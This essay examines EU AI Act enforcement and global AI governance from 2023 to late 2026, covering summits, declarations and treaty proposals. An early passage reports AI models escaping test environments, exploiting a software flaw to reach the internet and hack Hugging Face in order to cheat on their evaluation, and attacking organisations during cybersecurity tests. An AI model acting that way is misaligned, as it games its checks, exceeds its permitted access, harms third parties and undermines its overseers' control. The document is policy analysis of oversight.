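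The AI Office has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first requests for information in August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The safety team therefore had roughly one person for each company.

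By then the Office had specific incidents to ask about. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on their own evaluation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026).

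The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

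Voss was already impatient. In a Politico podcast summarised at the start of October in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), he said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. He belongs to von der Leyen's own party, so this was not routine opposition. He spoke before the press reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which address part of his complaint. But the Office had held its powers for only two months, and a regulator has to collect evidence before it can impose a fine that will survive in court.

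Benifei blamed a lack of resources, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Office already had the legal powers and that the Commission had to provide the political backing, money and expertise to use them. Political backing may be the hardest of these to provide. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

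Even with more staff, the EU AI Office would still depend on what companies choose to disclose. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argued that providers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Even the threshold of 10^25 operations relies initially on a laboratory's own count.

### Models that are still in testing

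The MEPs wanted rules for developing powerful AI as well as releasing it, and the incidents have made it urgent to know whether the Act covers both. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. But it also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from "development".

The Commission told Soares that the duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, saw no consensus on this. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market, and said using the Office's powers on unreleased models raised complex questions of interpretation.

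Gori's doubt is strongest for a model that a laboratory never intends to sell. For a model already on the market, the exemption should matter much less, even if the accident happens in a test. The Commission has also acted at least once on its broader reading, under which the Act covers incidents inside a laboratory. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

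On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies have a second possible defence, because both incidents happened after the duties applied but before the Commission gained the power to fine. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can review it and decide how far the rules apply inside a laboratory.

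## The request for a summit and what governments held instead

The MEPs wanted the TTC to prepare the summit's agenda at its next meeting, which took place in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, six weeks after their letter. The EU and the US mentioned neither an AI summit nor the letter in their joint statement (White House, 2023).

They did agree to give "special emphasis" to generative AI in their existing joint roadmap on how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy. Under that roadmap, expert groups had defined 65 key terms, with American, European and joint definitions, and mapped each side's work on technical standards. They also planned a catalogue of existing and emerging risks. This was useful groundwork, because without shared definitions two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by "risk". But it was work for officials and lacked the political weight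 of a summit. The ministers also promised to keep consulting industry, civil society and academia on AI, but left out legislators, whose involvement the MEPs had called critical.

### From Luleå to the Hiroshima process

At the press conference, Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president who co-chaired the meeting, said the EU and the US would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies within weeks and invite other countries to join. She presented it as a stopgap because the AI Act would not apply for years. The code does not appear in the joint statement, so the two sides had probably not settled much beyond the idea.

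The work moved to the G7, whose leaders had launched talks on generative AI, called the Hiroshima process, earlier in May. In Luleå the ministers described their own work on generative AI as a complement to those talks. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Under the voluntary code, developers should test models before release, have outsiders try to make them fail, publish their capabilities and limits, and share information about incidents. Since 2025 companies have been able to report through the OECD on how they apply the code, but they write those reports themselves.

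The Hiroshima principles are the 2023 agreement between governments that comes closest to what the MEPs wanted a summit to produce. Seven democracies and the EU wrote them without a global meeting. The principles cover development as well as deployment, and both the EU and the US endorsed them.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The United Kingdom organised the global meeting instead. On 7 June 2023, a week after the Luleå meeting, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced during a visit to Washington that his country would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. Biden supported the plan. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

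| | What the MEPs requested | What took place at Bletchley Park |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convener | Von der Leyen and Biden | Sunak |
| Rank of those attending | "High-level", with no further detail | Von der Leyen, US Vice President Kamala Harris and a few heads of government; mostly ministers otherwise |
| Countries | Not specified | 28, including the US and China, plus the EU |
| Agreed text | Preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI | The Bletchley Declaration, a shared account of the risks and a promise to cooperate on research |
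| Role of parliaments | Involvement of the European Parliament and the US Congress | No formal role |

Sunak focused the summit on "frontier AI", a term for the most capable general-purpose models and roughly what the MEPs had called very powerful AI. The outcome was further from their request. The governments acknowledged that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they did not agree on how to develop or control them. Sunak asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

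The texts that governments issued do not support the idea that the MEPs prompted the summit, although the dates alone might suggest it. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention the letter. When the British government announced the summit, it cited Sunak's talks with other G7 leaders and with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September 2023 von der Leyen called for a global framework on AI and quoted a warning from AI researchers and executives, not from MEPs.

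The letter's absence from official texts is weak evidence that it had no influence, because governments rarely credit open letters even when influenced by them. But the summit can be explained more simply without the letter. Sunak wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI, and after ChatGPT many people were asking governments to meet.

### Whether to invite China

The most disputed decision was Sunak's invitation to China, an issue on which the MEPs had avoided taking a position. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw it. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a tool for state control and national security, and that Britain should work with its allies. Sunak replied in a speech that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

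There are practical reasons to start among democracies, whatever one thinks of the Chinese government. Much safety work consists of finding out how models fail. A report showing how to make a model help with a cyberattack is also useful to an attacker, so governments will share it only with partners they trust. In 2023, American companies and Google DeepMind in London built most of the leading models, so a small group of allies could have covered them. A small group can also work quickly. The G7 published a code about five months after launching its process.

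However, an agreement among allies does not address the most common objection to restraint, that a rival will carry on. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that US officials and some technology executives argued in September 2026 that a slowdown could give China an advantage. Their concern is reasonable if China stays outside the agreement. The effects of losing control of a model would also cross borders, and the best-known arms control treaties were made between enemies.

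The two cases fit different kinds of agreement. Governments need to trust each other to share test results, but a limit on development has to include the main competitors, even if they don't trust each other, and needs a way to check that they comply. Sunak's programme partly reflected this difference. A Chinese vice-minister attended the first day, and China signed the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading companies that governments would help to test new models before release. The MEPs' plan had a similar order, with the EU and the US going first.

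### Later summits

The next summits kept the format but changed its purpose. Safety was still central in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below them. Investment and public benefit took up much more of the programme at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and neither the US nor the UK signed the final statement. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and gave priority to development and access.

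The shift was reasonable, because most of the countries that had joined the series have no laboratory training frontier models, and the price of access concerns them more immediately than the behaviour of the next model. But it moved the summits away from the subject the MEPs had wanted a summit to address.

Ministers of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and the forum became inactive after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

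### Von der Leyen's turn to the laboratories

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen told MEPs that Europe should help to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most capable models enough for safety work to keep up. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to "bring together the main frontier labs" and discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. Von der Leyen also promised to work with Canada, the UK and other partners on testing, verification and early warning.

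In 2023 the MEPs asked her to convene governments and took no position on a pause. Three years later she proposed to convene companies and took up the idea of slowing down, though on the companies' terms. She reasoned that chief executives themselves were saying it was time to slow work on self-improving models, and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

That is a reasonable ground for concern but a poor basis for policy, since it leaves the companies to decide how much slowing is enough. The phrase came from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear his rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness but saw no red lines and no indication of what Europe would do if a developer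 could not show that its system remained under human control. MEPs' responses were mixed. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) noted the sceptics' point that most leading developers are outside Europe.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Five days after the speech, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal that went further. They called on companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

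In 2023 the MEPs wanted one summit, on a date for leaders to choose, whereas under the Finnish-Norwegian plan a model's abilities would trigger the meeting. The plan would work only if states agreed beforehand on which abilities count and who measures them, and the leaders did not settle either question. The AI Act's threshold avoids some of this difficulty because it is based on the number of computing operations used to train a model rather than its abilities.

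*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists names from 20 countries, along with von der Leyen. A day later, with the call still open for endorsements, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. The main rivals, the US and China, did not sign, so the countries behind the call would mostly be asking an institution to supervise laboratories in two countries that had not agreed to it.

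Trump showed no interest and said within days that the world should leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this set him apart even from Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

### A treaty, inspectors and a forum

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes the plans that two of the twelve signatories of the 2023 letter put forward there.

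Sergey Lagodinsky, of the Greens, called for "a strategic AI restraint treaty", comparing it to arms control. He wanted to build on the Hiroshima process, make its rules binding and include both the US and China. In the 2023 letter, he and his colleagues had asked only non-democratic countries for restraint, but he now wanted it from the US as well.

Axel Voss, of the centre-right EPP, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. His plan also included mandatory tests before an AI system enters the market, incident notification, and liability.

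The nuclear agency's inspectors can weigh and count uranium, and enriching it for a weapon takes large plants. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours. Inspectors would have a better chance of monitoring the data centres where companies train models, for the reasons Tegmark gave in 2023. Voss's tests before market entry would have come too late to prevent the 2026 accidents that happened inside laboratories. Lagodinsky's treaty could in principle cover that earlier stage, but the Hiroshima code he wants to build on has no means of verification.

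Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist who had not signed the letter, made the proposal closest to the letter's. He asked the EU to convene a "Global Forum" with the US, China and other technological powers. He named China, which the signatories had not done, and did not make the forum depend on a joint invitation with Washington. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, supported the same approach, arguing that Europe had to "start talking to people that we don't agree with".

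Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, listed the places where governments already discuss AI, including the G7, the G20, the UN, the OECD and the network of national AI safety institutes. His list weakens the case for another discussion forum, but Lagodinsky and Voss both wanted obligations, and none of the bodies he named can inspect a laboratory.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, objected that Europe must also lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the rules. She was right that a country without laboratories has little to offer in a treaty on restraint, because it has no AI development of its own to limit. But the EU has a large market, and the AI Act already places duties on American companies that want to sell there. That gives the EU influence over products, though less over models that a company keeps for its own use.

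The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) that Parliament adopted a resolution on 12 November, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Unlike the 2023 letter, the resolution expressed the position of Parliament as a whole, though it binds no government.

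The non-proliferation model could disadvantage Europe. The nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons while the others gave up the right to build them, in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. A similar bargain for AI could make the lead of American and Chinese companies permanent. In the same resolution, MEPs called on the EU to "scale up European technology".

### Paris and the midterms

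The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had meanwhile convened a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom attended by video. On 9 November some of them signed a declaration in which the companies promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is more specific than the MEPs' 2023 appeal to laboratories. It also covers work inside the laboratory, where the scope of the AI Act is disputed. The promise is voluntary, however, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement.

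The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. The signatories credited earlier efforts by name, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Finnish-Norwegian call, but not the MEPs' letter. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

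Washington wanted a different form of cooperation, an alliance under American leadership. In the same week, European governments were resisting Trump's plan to upgrade that alliance, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A week later, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Xi's appeal committed him to little. China had signed neither the September call nor the Paris declaration, and he has not had to show whether he would accept inspectors.

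Uuk wrote that by late November Brussels was again looking towards a global deal, this time with the US midterm elections in mind. The Democrats had won control of Congress, and in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, Echikson and Bologa (2026) saw potential partners for European regulators in Congress. The MEPs had wanted both the president and Congress involved in 2023, but the president is now the obstacle. Only he can negotiate a treaty for the United States, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. Without a treaty, Congress could still pass rules on testing or incident reporting that resemble the EU's, but Trump could veto them.
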